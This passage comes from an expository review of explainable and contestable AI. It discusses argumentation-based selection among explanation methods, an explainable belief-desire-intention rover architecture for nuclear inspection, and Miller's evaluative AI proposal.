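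*Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) notes that counterfactual explanations are unlikely to contain enough information to contest a decision in court. It also found that submissions calling for explanations gave little detail about what an explanation for that purpose should include.

### Combining the methods

Designers can include several explanation methods and use argumentation to choose between them. *Clash of the Explainers* (Methnani, Dignum and Theodorou, 2023) proposes a system that does this. In the paper's example, an estate agency's AI system predicts the price of a house, and the seller wants to know why. The proposed system holds facts about the seller's needs and knowledge, and about the strengths and weaknesses of each explanation method. These become arguments for and against each method in one of Dung's frameworks, and the system uses a method whose argument is accepted.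 For this seller, it might reject LIME and accept counterfactuals.

The seller or an auditor could then dispute the choice, for instance by objecting that the agency picked the method that made its price look best. But the argument graph would explain only why the seller received a counterfactual. The counterfactual would still have to explain the price, and the graph would not make it any more faithful. The design also assumes that somebody has already described the seller's needs accurately, and Methnani and colleagues say it still needs testing with people.

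Luckcuck and colleagues combine stored beliefs with a way to test hypothetical actions. Their example is a rover that patrols a nuclear waste store, taking radiation readings near steel drums. All the rover's information passes through a central component. This component contains a belief-desire-intention agent, which chooses the plans, and an explainer, which records what triggered them. Neural networks handle narrower tasks, such as recognising objects.

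If an operator asks why the rover went to waypoint C instead of B, the rover can answer that its sensors detected an obstacle on the way to B. It could include the picture so the operator could check whether the obstacle was real. If an inspector asked why the rover cannot go to a particular waypoint, the explainer would have the agent work through the instruction without moving, then report that the waypoint was too close to a drum. This dry run addresses the hypothetical questions that participants in Wachowiak and colleagues' study ranked highly.

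Luckcuck and colleagues describe the architecture in a vision paper and leave building it to future work. An argument graph could fit inside the central component and add the objections behind each choice of plan, but the camera would still need a separate check.

*Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (2026) connects argumentation with Tim Miller's proposal for "evaluative AI". As Liedeker and colleagues describe the proposal, a system should offer evidence for and against the possible decisions and let a person weigh it and decide. This approach suits a doctor with three possible diagnoses and time to think better than a robot at a lift door, which has to decide whether to enter before the doors close.
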